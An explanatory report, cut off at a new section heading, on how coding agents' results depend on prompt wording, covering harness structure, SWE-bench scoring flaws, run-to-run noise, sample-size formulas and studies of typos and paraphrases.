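# Prompt sensitivity in AI coding agents: measuring it, tracing it, and reducing it with generated prompts and human input

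## What a coding agent reads, and what it means for it to depend on a prompt

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to read, edit and test code over many steps. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenHands. People steer these agents mostly with text, and any text that goes into the model is a prompt. An agent can succeed on a task with one prompt and fail with another that describes the same task. This matters to people who rely on an agent's work and to people who compare agents, because the wording of the prompt may determine which agent does better.

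Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven such systems and define an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is all the software around the model: its standing instructions, tools, memory and control code. Some papers call it a scaffold.

### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a user types, "The monthly report leaves out the last day of the month. Please fix it." The harness puts this message after its own standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends the whole text to the model. The model can only produce text, so it writes a tool call asking to search the repository (the project's code and its history) for "monthly report". The harness runs the search, adds the results to the end of the text and sends everything to the model again. The model then requests a file, which contains a comparison that means "before the end date"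 where it should mean "on or before". The model issues an edit and runs the project's tests. One test fails because another function relied on the old behaviour, so the model edits that function too and reruns the tests, which pass. The model writes a short summary with no tool call in it, and the harness stops.

Real agents can be nearly this simple. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system and the smallest of the eleven that Barbaste and colleagues include, has about 100 lines of Python. It puts the standing instructions and the user's task in a list of messages. Then it repeatedly checks the limits on cost and steps, sends the list to the model, runs the shell commands that come back, and adds their output to the list. Its makers report results in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, though the figures come from different models and dates. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut,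 2026) compares thirteen open-source agents and finds tools for reading, searching, editing and running code in every one that lets the model choose its own actions. Most of the thirteen also add to the basic loop, for example with a cycle in which the harness sends failed tests back to the model for repair.

The text the model reads grows with each step of the agent's loop. In Codex, according to OpenAI, each new user message goes to the model together with the conversation's earlier messages and tool calls. So a phrase that changes the agent's first search also changes what the model reads ten steps later. The full record of a run (the model's reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned) is called the trajectory. Trajectories are the main evidence of where two runs diverged.

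### The layers of the prompt

The user's sentence is often a small part of what the model reads. The rest comes from other people, including some the user doesn't know.

| Layer | Who writes it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt: standing instructions placed before every request | The agent's maker | The maker; in some agents also the user, through settings |
| Tool descriptions | The agent's maker, and the makers of any added tools | The same people; the user, by adding or removing tools |
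| Context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | The project's developers | Anyone who can edit the repository; sometimes the agent |
| User request | The user or, on a benchmark, the author of the task | The same person |
| Earlier steps and tool output | The model, and the programs it runs | Nobody directly; indirectly, anyone whose text sits in a file or web page that the agent opens |

According to the software company ZenML's summary of OpenAI's own account, Codex's prompt starts with a system message that OpenAI's server controls, followed in order by the tool definitions, the instructions, and the input, which includes the context file and the user's message. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex now fetches its instructions for each model from a server while it runs. OpenAI can therefore change them without releasing a new version of the program, so the prompt may change from one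 week to the next even if the user installs nothing.

The layers are less separate than a table suggests. In Pi, a deliberately small open-source agent, each tool adds its own guidance to the system prompt, so switching a tool off also changes the instructions. Gemini CLI, Google's agent, merges context files from the user's home folder, extensions and the project. The model can edit those files with its ordinary editing tools, so it can write part of its own future prompt.

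Layers can also conflict. The system prompt of Mistral Vibe, a coding agent, opens with a ranking of seven levels: critical instructions, the user, the repository's AGENTS.md, the user's own AGENTS.md, the prompt's defaults, added skills and tools, and last, any outside material, which the model should treat only as data. Because this ranking is itself text in the prompt, it works only to the extent that the model follows it.

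Rombaut distinguishes a line in a CLAUDE.md file that asks for tests before each commit (a saved change to the code) from a loop in the harness that runs them. The line's wording can affect whether the agent follows it, but the loop runs the tests regardless. According to the description of the editing tool in the open-source agent OpenCode, the tool returns an error if the agent edits a file it has not read. Barbaste and colleagues found no such check in the tool's source code. Anyone investigating an agent's behavior should find out early whether a rule is enforced by code or only written in the prompt.

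### Four things that look alike

An agent fixes the report bug one time and misses it another time. This could have at least four causes, and people often use "prompt sensitivity" loosely for all of them.

Prompt sensitivity, in the strict sense, is a change in an agent's results or behavior when someone changes a prompt's wording, order or layout without changing what it asks for. For example, an agent might fix a bug when the user writes "include the last day of the month in the report" but miss it when the user writes "the report should also cover the month's last day".

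Prompt dependency is reliance on a particular prompt, so that results get worse when the prompt, the model or the kind of task changes. For example, a team might tune its system prompt until one model fixes nine bugs in ten, then switch to another model and find that it fixes fewer with the same prompt. Some agents already use different prompts for different models. Barbaste and colleagues report that OpenCode keeps nine base prompts and picks one by the model's name. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, sends prompt blocks that require tool use to GPT, Gemini and several other model families, but never to Claude. In code comments, its developers cite failures they saw in particular models. These practices are good evidence that developers believe prompt dependency is a problem, but they don't measure how large it is.

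A request is underspecified when it leaves out information needed to decide whether a result is correct. For example, a user might not say which time zone determines when the month ends, then reject a fix that assumes the wrong one.

Run-to-run variation is the difference between runs of the same agent on the same task with the same prompt. For example, an agent might fix a bug in only seven runs out of ten. This variation arises largely because a model usually picks each next word partly at random.

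The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. If a request omits a necessary time zone, the remedy is to ask the user, since rewording the request won't supply it. When a team tries two wordings once each and keeps the one that did better, the difference may be due to chance. And a "rewording" that adds a new fact has repaired an underspecified request, so its success is not evidence of sensitivity to wording.

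### How researchers score success

Most studies of coding agents use tests to judge the results, so that the verdict does not depend on anyone's taste. The standard source of these tests is *SWE-bench*. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects. They selected the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

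The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and must produce a patch (a file of edits). The evaluators apply the patch and run two sets of tests: tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, and regression tests, which check that everything else still works. These are called hidden tests because the agent does not see them. A task counts as resolved only if all the tests pass. The resolution rate is the share of tasks resolved. Agents usually get one attempt at each task, and papers write the resulting rate as Pass@1. The best model in the 2023 paper, Claude 2, reached 1.96%.

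Many of the original tasks were unfair, some because the issue text allowed several readings while the tests accepted only one. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task, and in 2024 published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the company had abandoned that set too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. Reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them, which is about 82 tasks, or one in six of the whole set. In one task, the hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so an agent can fix the bug completely and still fail. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the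 original fixes or task descriptions, evidently because it had seen them in training.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) was meant to be harder and cleaner. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories: 731 public, 858 held back, and 276 from private company code. The reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. To remove ambiguity, people added a list of requirements to each task and, where the tests need them, the exact names of functions and classes. The scores therefore measure how well an agent follows detailed instructions, and are little evidence of how it handles vague ones. Deng and colleagues also gave every model the same default prompt. If different prompts suit different models, the ranking depends partly on that choice of prompt.

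Leading models' scores on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the company's earlier recommendation of the benchmark. Underspecified prompts are one of the four main kinds of flaw. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose prompt called for one space, while the hidden test passed only with two. Such tasks can mislead a study of wording, because a new phrasing may gain a point by hinting at the hidden requirement. That gain would look like prompt sensitivity even though the new phrasing had supplied missing information.

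Changes in a resolution rate also need careful reading, because the same change can be described in several ways. The best score on Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's audit. That is a gain of 6 percentage points, a gain of 8 percent relative to the starting score, and a fall of about 24 percent in the share of unsolved tasks. All three descriptions are correct, so someone selling prompts can choose the one that sounds best. On a set of 500 tasks, each task accounts for 0.2 percentage points.

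### Where the concern came from

Prompt wording was already a concern before today's agents existed. *Piloting Copilot and Codex* (Döderlein, Khelladi and colleagues, 2022) studied GitHub's code-completion tool Copilot and OpenAI's language model Codex, which is not the current agent of that name. In one example, Copilot was given a description of a function, `choose_num`, that should return the largest even number between two given numbers, or −1 if there is none. Copilot wrote a program that returned the smallest. The researchers added the sentence "Write a quick algorithm to solve this problem", which contains no information about the problem, and Copilot wrote a correct program. When they then removed the worked examples from the description, the answer was wrong again.

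This example is striking but weak evidence, because the paper shows only one program for each prompt and Copilot's randomness setting was unknown, so chance may have played a part. Taking out the worked examples also removed content from the prompt, so the change was more than a rewording. The wider experiment, on 446 problems, provides stronger evidence. Varying the prompt and the randomness raised Codex's success rate from 22.44% to as much as 79.27%. The best settings differed from problem to problem, so there was no single best prompt to adopt.

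A year later, in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts: capitalization, spacing, the mark between a label and its text, and the numbering style. On 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they measured the spread, which is the difference between a model's accuracy under its best and worst layouts. With ten random layouts per task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. A layout that worked well for one model often worked poorly for another.

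In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity came from rigid scoring, which marked correct answers wrong when they were in an unexpected form. On one science test, the accuracy of the model Gemma-2 varied across twelve prompts with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a second language model judged the answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. This is a good objection, but it does not account for all of the sensitivity. When people checked samples of the answers by hand, only 73% of the questions had the same verdict under all twelve prompts. Average accuracy can hold steady while individual answers change between right and wrong, which matters to a developer with one bug to fix.

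None of these three studies tested an agent. Unlike Copilot in 2022, an agent can run its code, see the failure and try again, which should remove some effects of wording. But it also takes many more steps, and a small difference can enter at any of them. Hidden tests don't depend on how an answer is phrased, but they can be strict about other details, as `get_annotation` shows.

### The order of work

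Someone who suspects that a coding agent is sensitive to its prompt can start by running the original prompt and several rewordings meant to preserve its meaning, many times each. If results differ more between wordings than between repeated runs of one wording, the next step is to read the trajectories at the point where good and bad runs diverge, and to check whether the better wording contained a fact that the worse one lacked. If a fact was missing, the user can ask the person who knows it. Otherwise, the user can change the prompt by hand or with a prompt optimizer, a program that proposes prompts, scores them on tasks and keeps the better ones. The last step is to test the new prompt on held-out tasks, which played no part in choosing it, and to repeat that test whenever the model changes.

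## Measuring the effect of wording apart from chance

To measure the effect of wording, researchers have to find out how much results vary between runs of the same prompt and allow for that variation. They first choose tasks and write rewordings, then check that each rewording still asks for the same thing, run every wording several times, and compare the results task by task.

### Choosing the tasks

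On many tasks an agent gets the same result nearly every time. *Robo-SWE* (2026), a benchmark built from robot software, tested five combinations of model, harness and effort setting three times each on 236 tasks. All 15 runs solved 83 of the tasks, none solved another 81, and results varied on the remaining 72. A change of wording can only worsen results on tasks the agent always solves and only improve them on tasks it never solves. Tasks with mixed results are the most sensitive to wording, but their results also vary most by chance.

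Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, tested whether agents still fix bugs when the surrounding code is rewritten without changing what it does. They kept the request the same, but their design also works for testing changes to requests. They started from tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved. With one harness, the four models they tested solved 89% of the SWE-bench Verified runs before any changes to the code, so the experiment had much more room to find losses than gains.

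The tasks have to be chosen before the comparison begins. If someone tries a new prompt only on tasks the agent has just failed, the results will usually improve, because some of those failures were bad luck.

### Writing and checking the rewordings

For the monthly report that leaves out its last day, "The last day of the month is missing from the monthly report, please correct that" is a fair rewording of the request. "The date comparison in the monthly report leaves out the last day" is not, because it also tells the agent where to look.

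According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), rewordings measure the same thing only if they keep the task, any inserted benchmark content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method constant. In *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter rule to short programming problems. They had a model rewrite each problem as a frustrated, confident or tired programmer might write it, while keeping function signatures, type annotations and import statements the same. They then checked the structure and interface of every version. Such checks protect the parts of a prompt that tests depend on most directly, but they can miss a changed requirement in the prose.

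An automatic similarity score is a weaker check. In *Code Roulette*, Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2026) scored their paraphrases with BERTScore, which compares a language model's representations of the words in two texts, and got values between 0.95 and 1. But all 26,532 of their comparisons between generated programs also scored above 0.91, so they chose another measure for the programs. A score that stays so high could easily fail to reflect the difference between "before" and "on or before", which is the whole bug in the monthly report.

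Asking a model to preserve a prompt's meaning doesn't guarantee that it will, either. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One sample rewording says the tower is in France and asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. The only paraphrase filtering they describe removes formatting debris and texts under ten characters.

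Someone who didn't write the rewordings can catch most such cases by listing the information and requirements in each version, then comparing the lists. Asking whether any patch would be right under one version but wrong under another also helps.

### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's score varies when the same configuration is run repeatedly. They tested three open models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation, which is roughly the scores' typical distance from their average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. So a developer who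 runs two equally good prompts once each can easily see one beat the other by two points.

Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each next word. At a high temperature the model often picks less likely words, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one. The same prompt can still produce different runs at temperature 0, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which other requests they are processing at the same time. When two words are almost equally likely, this rounding can change which one the model picks, and that changes the text it continues from. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs at temperature 0 still diverged, usually within the first 1% of the trajectory. The standard deviation did not fall in any of the six pairs they compared.

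Setting the temperature to 0 can also change how well the agent performs. DeepSWE-preview, one of the three models, solved 31.4% of tasks in one harness at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0. Testing it at 0 would have meant measuring a much weaker agent, with noise still in the results.

These three models are well behind today's leading ones, some of which are steadier. *EvoWeb* (2026) tests agents on web applications that change over time. It reports that Claude Fable 5's grade had a standard deviation of 0.004 over three runs, while the gaps between tiers of models are 0.05 or more. The standard deviation was about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose grades differ by only 0.001. Noise varies this much between models, so testers should measure it for their own agent.

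### Steadiness across several attempts

An average resolution rate may not show whether an agent is dependable. Suppose an agent solves half the tasks every time with one wording, and every task half the time with another. Both wordings give a resolution rate of 50%, but a developer would probably prefer the first when there is only one chance to get a fix right and the second when retrying is easy.

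Researchers use two measures to tell these cases apart. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. To estimate them, run every task m times and count the successes on each task, c. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. Then:

pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(m, k)

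The fraction in the first formula is the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only failures, and the fraction in the second is the share that contain only successes. If an agent solves a task in seven runs out of ten, there are 120 ways to pick three of those runs. One of these groups contains only failures and 35 contain only successes, so pass@3 is 99% and pass^3 is 29%. With k = 1, both measures equal the ordinary resolution rate.

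The gap between the share of tasks an agent solves at least once and the share it solves in every run is often large. In *XRepoSkill* (2026), a plain mini-SWE-agent running a DeepSeek model solved 45.6% of a set of long tasks on average, but it solved 77.9% at least once in four runs and 17.7% in all four. Stronger agents tend to be more consistent. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 60.2% of the *Robo-SWE* tasks at least once in three runs and 51.7% in all three. A rewording that raises pass^k, the share of tasks solved in all k runs, makes the agent more dependable even if the average resolution rate stays the same, and comparing only averages would miss this.

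### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a tester runs each of two prompts n times on the same set of tasks. Let s be the standard deviation of a single run's score and d the true difference between the prompts' mean scores.

The average of n runs has variance (the square of the standard deviation) s²/n. The variance of the difference between two independent averages is the sum of their variances, so the measured difference has variance 2s²/n and standard deviation s√(2/n).

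The tester must decide how large a measured difference has to be before it counts. To raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when the prompts are equally good, the threshold should lie 1.96 of these standard deviations from zero. Call that number z_a. If the prompts really do differ by d, the measured difference will scatter around d. For it to pass the threshold 80% of the time, d must lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond the threshold. Call that z_b. So d must be at least (z_a + z_b) × s√(2/n), and solving for n gives:

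n = 2(z_a + z_b)² s² / d²

With these values, 2(z_a + z_b)² is about 15.7. If s is 1.5 points and the tester wants to detect a difference of 2 points, n is 15.7 × 2.25 / 4, or 8.8, so each prompt needs 9 runs. For a difference of 1 point it needs 36, because halving the difference quadruples the runs. Bjarnason and colleagues give the numbers for the smallest, median and largest noise they observed:

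| True difference | s = 0.7 points | s = 1.5 points | s = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

The formula assumes that scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Bjarnason and colleagues tested this and found no clear departure in 11 of the 12 configurations, although ten runs are too few for a sensitive test.

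These numbers are for 500 tasks. With 50 tasks of the same kind, s is about 3.2 times larger, and the formula gives ten times as many runs. Nine runs of 500 tasks and about 90 runs of 50 tasks therefore require about the same number of attempts and detect the same difference. The total number of attempts matters most, and here it is roughly 4,400 per prompt. A team that runs 50 tasks three times can detect only large effects.

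The tester also needs a good estimate of s, and the spread of a few total scores gives a poor one. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) recommends calculating the variance across runs for each task, then combining the results. In a simulated example with 100 questions and five runs, the usual estimate from the five totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the separate questions.

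### Comparing task by task

The choice of task affects the outcome far more than most rewordings of a prompt do. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) measured how strongly the outcomes of repeated attempts at the same task agree, on a scale where 0 means that sharing a task makes no difference and 1 means that the attempts always agree. It found values of 0.71 or higher in all four of its collections of runs. If each prompt were tested on a different set of tasks, differences in difficulty between the sets could hide the effect of wording.

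The tester should therefore try every wording on the same tasks. For each task, the tester subtracts the success rate under the original prompt from the rate under the rewording, then averages these differences across tasks. Wang shows how much this helps on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. When two models each solve about half of the problems, the gap between their scores must reach 11 points to count as significant if the analysis ignores which problems each model solved. Comparing the results problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

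Mahmud and colleagues made this kind of comparison for 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. They ran each of 54 tasks 20 times with the original code and once with each of 20 altered versions. To see how far chance could move each average, they simulated new outcomes 20,000 times from the observed success rates and took the range that held the middle 95% of the results. That range excluded zero in 6 of the 16 combinations, all of them losses. Chance alone would produce about one such result, so this is good evidence of an average effect.

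Their evidence about single tasks is much weaker. With 20 runs on each side, only differences of about 25 points or more can be distinguished from noise. Only 14 of 432 pairings of a task with a model and harness (3%) passed that test, no more than false positives could produce at a 5% error rate. The most extreme cases, a loss of 50 points and a gain of 55, are probably too large to be chance. But identifying the tasks on which an agent is sensitive to wording takes many more than 20 runs per side. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) uses 52 runs for each pairing it compares, which gives a more precise estimate, but it covers only one coding task.

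A similar limit applies to whole benchmarks. More runs on the same 500 tasks give a more precise comparison of two prompts on those tasks, but they can't show how the prompts would compare on another 500. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and never change their answers. Their scores don't vary between runs, yet a different set of equally good questions could easily reverse their order. A claim about future tasks needs a margin of error that accounts for the choice of tasks as well as variation between runs. One way to get it is to randomly sample both tasks and runs.

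### Separating the effect of wording from noise

With more than two wordings, a tester can measure how much they differ as a group. Suppose a tester runs five wordings nine times each, and the five average scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Part of that spread is noise. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, averages of nine runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 / √9, or 0.5 points. The average scores of five copies of the same prompt would therefore be expected to vary by about that much.

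Independent sources of variation add up as variances, so the noise must be subtracted as a variance rather than by taking 0.5 from 0.8. The observed variance is 0.8², or 0.64, and noise accounts for 0.5², or 0.25. That leaves a variance of 0.39 for wording, which is a standard deviation of about 0.62. Changing the wording therefore typically moves this agent's score by about 0.62 points, less than half as much as running it again.

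This estimate is rough because it rests on only five wordings. If wording had no effect, the five averages would still spread by 0.8 points or more about one time in 27. The 95% range for the true figure is zero to about 2.2 points. More runs would narrow this range somewhat, but five prompts would still be a small sample of the ways to phrase a request.

The best way to divide a fixed number of runs between new versions and repeats depends on what is being measured. Mahmud and colleagues wanted the average effect of their alterations, and they prove that the most precise estimate comes from making as many altered versions as possible and running each once. A run on a new version samples both the variety of versions and the agent's randomness, whereas a repeat samples only the randomness. But single runs can't show how much the versions differ from one another. *Brittlebench* (2026), for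 example, divides the variation in models' scores between the difficulty of the questions and the wording of the prompts. Where each wording of a question gets only one run, the share assigned to wording also includes chance, so it is an upper limit on the effect of wording.

### Counting the tasks whose outcome changed

Another way to measure sensitivity is to count the tasks that an agent solves under one wording and fails under another. This catches changes that cancel out in an average, but the count also includes changes due to chance. Suppose an agent has a 0.7 chance of solving a task. The chance that a first run succeeds and a second fails is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, and the reverse is equally likely. Two runs with an identical prompt therefore disagree 42% of the time. If a study ran the original prompt once and a rewording once on many such tasks, and 42% of the outcomes changed, it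 would have found no effect of wording.

To separate the effect of wording from chance, researchers can run the original prompt at least twice and count how often the results differ, which gives a same-prompt baseline. They can then check whether results differ more often than this when the prompt is reworded. The baseline equals pass@2 minus pass^2, which is the chance that exactly one of two runs succeeds.

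The baseline can be high even when total scores look stable. If total scores over 500 tasks have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and chance affects each task independently, two identical runs will have different outcomes on about 22% of the tasks. That is about 110 tasks, even though the total typically changes by only a point or two.

Paleyes and colleagues included such a baseline when they compared the structure of generated programs, on a scale where 1 means identical. On 22 open-ended tasks of their own, programs generated from the same unaltered prompt at temperature 0 had a similarity of only 0.7. Changing 10% of the prompt lowered the similarity to below 0.5. The changes clearly had an effect, but measuring the drop from 1 instead of 0.7 would have made it look more than twice as large. Lower similarity does not necessarily mean worse code, because two very different programs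 can both be correct.

### The prompt-robustness ratio

Rabanser and colleagues propose a single number for an agent's robustness to rewording:

R_prompt = min(Acc_para / Acc_0, 1)

Acc_0 is the agent's accuracy with the original instructions, and Acc_para is its accuracy with paraphrases. A result of 1 means no loss of accuracy, and anything above 1 counts as 1. To get the two accuracies, the researchers ran each task five times with its original wording and had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of it, imitating the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users. They tested 15 models on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Neither is a coding benchmark, but the measure would work the same way for coding agents.

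The ratio is easy to compute and explain, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that opposite changes cancel out. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks with the original wording, and the paraphrases make it fail 10 of those and solve 10 others. Both accuracies are 60%, so the ratio is 1 and the agent looks perfectly robust, even though a fifth of the outcomes changed.

The other weakness is that the cap makes noise look like a loss. If wording has no effect, the measured ratio will be above 1 about as often as below it. The cap lowers the high values to 1 and leaves the low ones unchanged, so the average falls below 1. With normally distributed noise, the shortfall is about 0.4 (exactly 1/√(2π)) times the noise's standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.05, an agent unaffected by wording will score 0.98 on average.

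The shortfall grows when there are few tasks or the baseline accuracy is low. Rabanser and colleagues use only 26 τ-bench tasks, because others had errors. If an agent solves 60% of them and is about as variable as a typical agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, five runs per task on each side would give the ratio a standard deviation of about 0.07. The agent would then appear to lose about 3% of its accuracy to rewording even if it lost none. Weaker agents would appear to lose more, so part of any apparent link between capability and robustness could come from the formula.

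Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of metrics is subjective, but they don't discuss either problem. Both are easy to fix. Reporting either the uncapped ratio or the difference in accuracy, with a margin of error, would remove the bias. The five runs with the original wording already provide a baseline, so the same data could show whether paraphrasing a prompt changes more outcomes than repeating it.

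### Common errors and how they show

The most common error is to run each prompt only once. If five equally good prompts get one run each and s is 1.5 points, the best will beat the worst by about 3.5 points on average. The gap grows as more wordings are tried, so there is reason to distrust any best-minus-worst figure reported without a noise estimate. The problem also occurs outside coding. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that 10–34% of the variation in models' output came from sampling the same model repeatedly with the same prompt. Papers that make this error usually don't report the number of runs or a margin of error. Readers can sometimes detect it from the scores, because a single run over 500 tasks can only produce multiples of 0.2%. A score of 74.3% must therefore be an average, but if every score in a table ends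 in an even digit, the scores probably come from single runs.

When a rewording has changed the task, the gain tends to come from a few tasks and to recur in nearly every run. Comparing the two prompts for those tasks usually reveals a file name, a value or a requirement that the original lacks. The tester can confirm that this fact made the difference by adding it to the original wording and checking whether the gap closes.

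A third error is to draw conclusions from a single favorite paraphrase. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) tested several versions of an instruction to consider multiple approaches. All of them increased the agents' use of resources, but the increase ranged from 3.0 times the baseline for a concise version to 6.7 times for a verbose one. Testing either version alone would have correctly shown an increase but given a misleading estimate of its size. This error is easy to spot when a study prints one alternative prompt and doesn't mention how many others were tried. If the printed prompt was the best of several, its score probably includes some luck. The highest-scoring of five equally good prompts, with nine runs each, will look about 0.6 points better than it is, and that advantage will tend to disappear when someone runs it again.

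## Wording or missing information: what changes the result

When two prompts give different results for reasons other than chance, they may word the same request differently, or one may leave out information that the other includes. Experiments on short functions have mostly changed the wording, often by damaging it. In a newer experiment on whole repositories, which changed wording and content separately, content mattered far more.

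### Typos, synonyms and layout in short functions

This research follows the pattern set by ReCode, a 2022 benchmark that applies 28 kinds of change to short Python problems. The changes alter a function's name, its layout, the code already written, or the docstring, which is the comment describing what the function should do. ReCode tested the early models CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J.

Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025) extended ReCode to Java, C++ and JavaScript in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*. They took 164 programming problems, raised the number of tests from about 7 per problem to more than 700, and applied 29 kinds of change. They tested six models with about 7 billion parameters or fewer. In one example, a CodeGen model correctly completed a function named `greatestCommonDivisor`, but when a typo changed the name to `grewtestCommonDivisor`, the model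 wrote a different loop that gave wrong answers.

The largest drop Rabbi and colleagues report is about 90%, for the smallest model, InCoder-1B, with altered Java docstrings. But for each kind of change, their main measure counts a problem as solved only if the model succeeds on all five altered prompts, while the original prompt needs only one success. A model that solves a problem in 90% of runs, whatever the wording, would succeed five times in a row only 59% of the time, so this measure would show a 34% drop even though wording had no effect. They used a low temperature, 0.2, which makes runs more alike, so chance can't explain a 90% drop, but it could account for part of the smaller ones.

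Under a looser rule that required three successes out of five, the verdict typically changed on 5% to 20% of problems, counting changes in both directions, and some Java scores rose slightly. Java was the most robust of the three languages and C++ the least. Larger models were not reliably more robust than smaller ones, and having a model repair the docstrings first helped only slightly.

Many of the altered prompts were also in worse English than users would write. One tool that inserts synonyms turned "an input list of strings" into "an input stimulation list of strings", and a tool that changes tenses produced "a gave prefix". Although annotators rated the meaning as almost fully preserved (about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1), results like these show more about how models handle garbled text than about how they respond to different phrasing.

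The study by Paleyes and colleagues separates these cases better, though it measures how similar the generated programs are, not whether they are correct. It covers GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. As the share of mistyped characters rose to 60%, similarity to the original programs fell to about 0.3 on a scale where 1 means identical, then levelled off. By that point the prompts were unreadable. Synonyms reduced similarity much less. It dropped when the first 10% of words changed, then declined slowly, ending just below 0.5 for two of the models and never falling below 0.6 for Gemini. Paraphrases had a similar effect to synonyms.

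Paleyes and colleagues tested models on 20 widely circulated problems from the practice site LeetCode, 20 that LeetCode published after the models' training had ended, and 22 open-ended tasks of their own. The models were least sensitive to prompt changes on the old problems and most sensitive on the open-ended tasks. A model that has seen a problem many times can recognize it from a damaged description. Leading models can also reproduce some fixes from the agent benchmark SWE-bench Verified, so tests on such tasks may understate how much wording matters on private code.

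### When a typo ends up in the program

*Brittlebench* checks whether programs are correct. It tests two open models on HumanEval with the original prompts and with three groups of changes. Word-level changes include typos, deleted words, extra spaces, and split or merged words. Padding puts quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt. The third group adds context, such as a persona or an emotional appeal.

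| Model | Original | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 37.2% | 0.9% | 30.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47.6% | 1.8% | 36.8% | 40.2% |

The word-level changes reduced both models' HumanEval scores almost to zero because the models copied the broken spelling into their code. When the prompt contained split words, one model wrote `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`. The logic is right, but Python can't run it. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems with numeric answers, the same group of changes lowered Llama's score by only 3.2 points and Qwen's by 14.9. So most of the drop on HumanEval probably came from broken spelling in the code, and much less from misunderstanding the task.

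This failure provides little evidence about sensitivity to rewording in the strict sense, since a variable's name is part of a program's content. An agent should also recover from it, because Python reports a syntax error the first time the agent runs the code, and the agent can then fix it. Copied damage is more dangerous where nothing checks it, such as in a configuration key or in text shown to users.

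Paraphrases lowered scores far less than typos did. *Brittlebench* compared three types of paraphrase on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each model's most harmful type lowered its score by 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by at most 1.2 points for six open models. The most harmful word-level change lowered every model's score by 6.5 to 9.4 points. The paraphrases may have been easier to read than a person's would be, because GPT-4o wrote them and models tend to standardize language.

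GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, was an exception and lost up to 5.7 points to paraphrasing. But it also lost 3.5 to 4.8 points under seven other changes, some as slight as adding spaces around punctuation. Losses this similar suggest a common cause other than the wording, perhaps a difference in how those runs were set up, but there is no way to tell with only one run per prompt.

### What developers actually ask for

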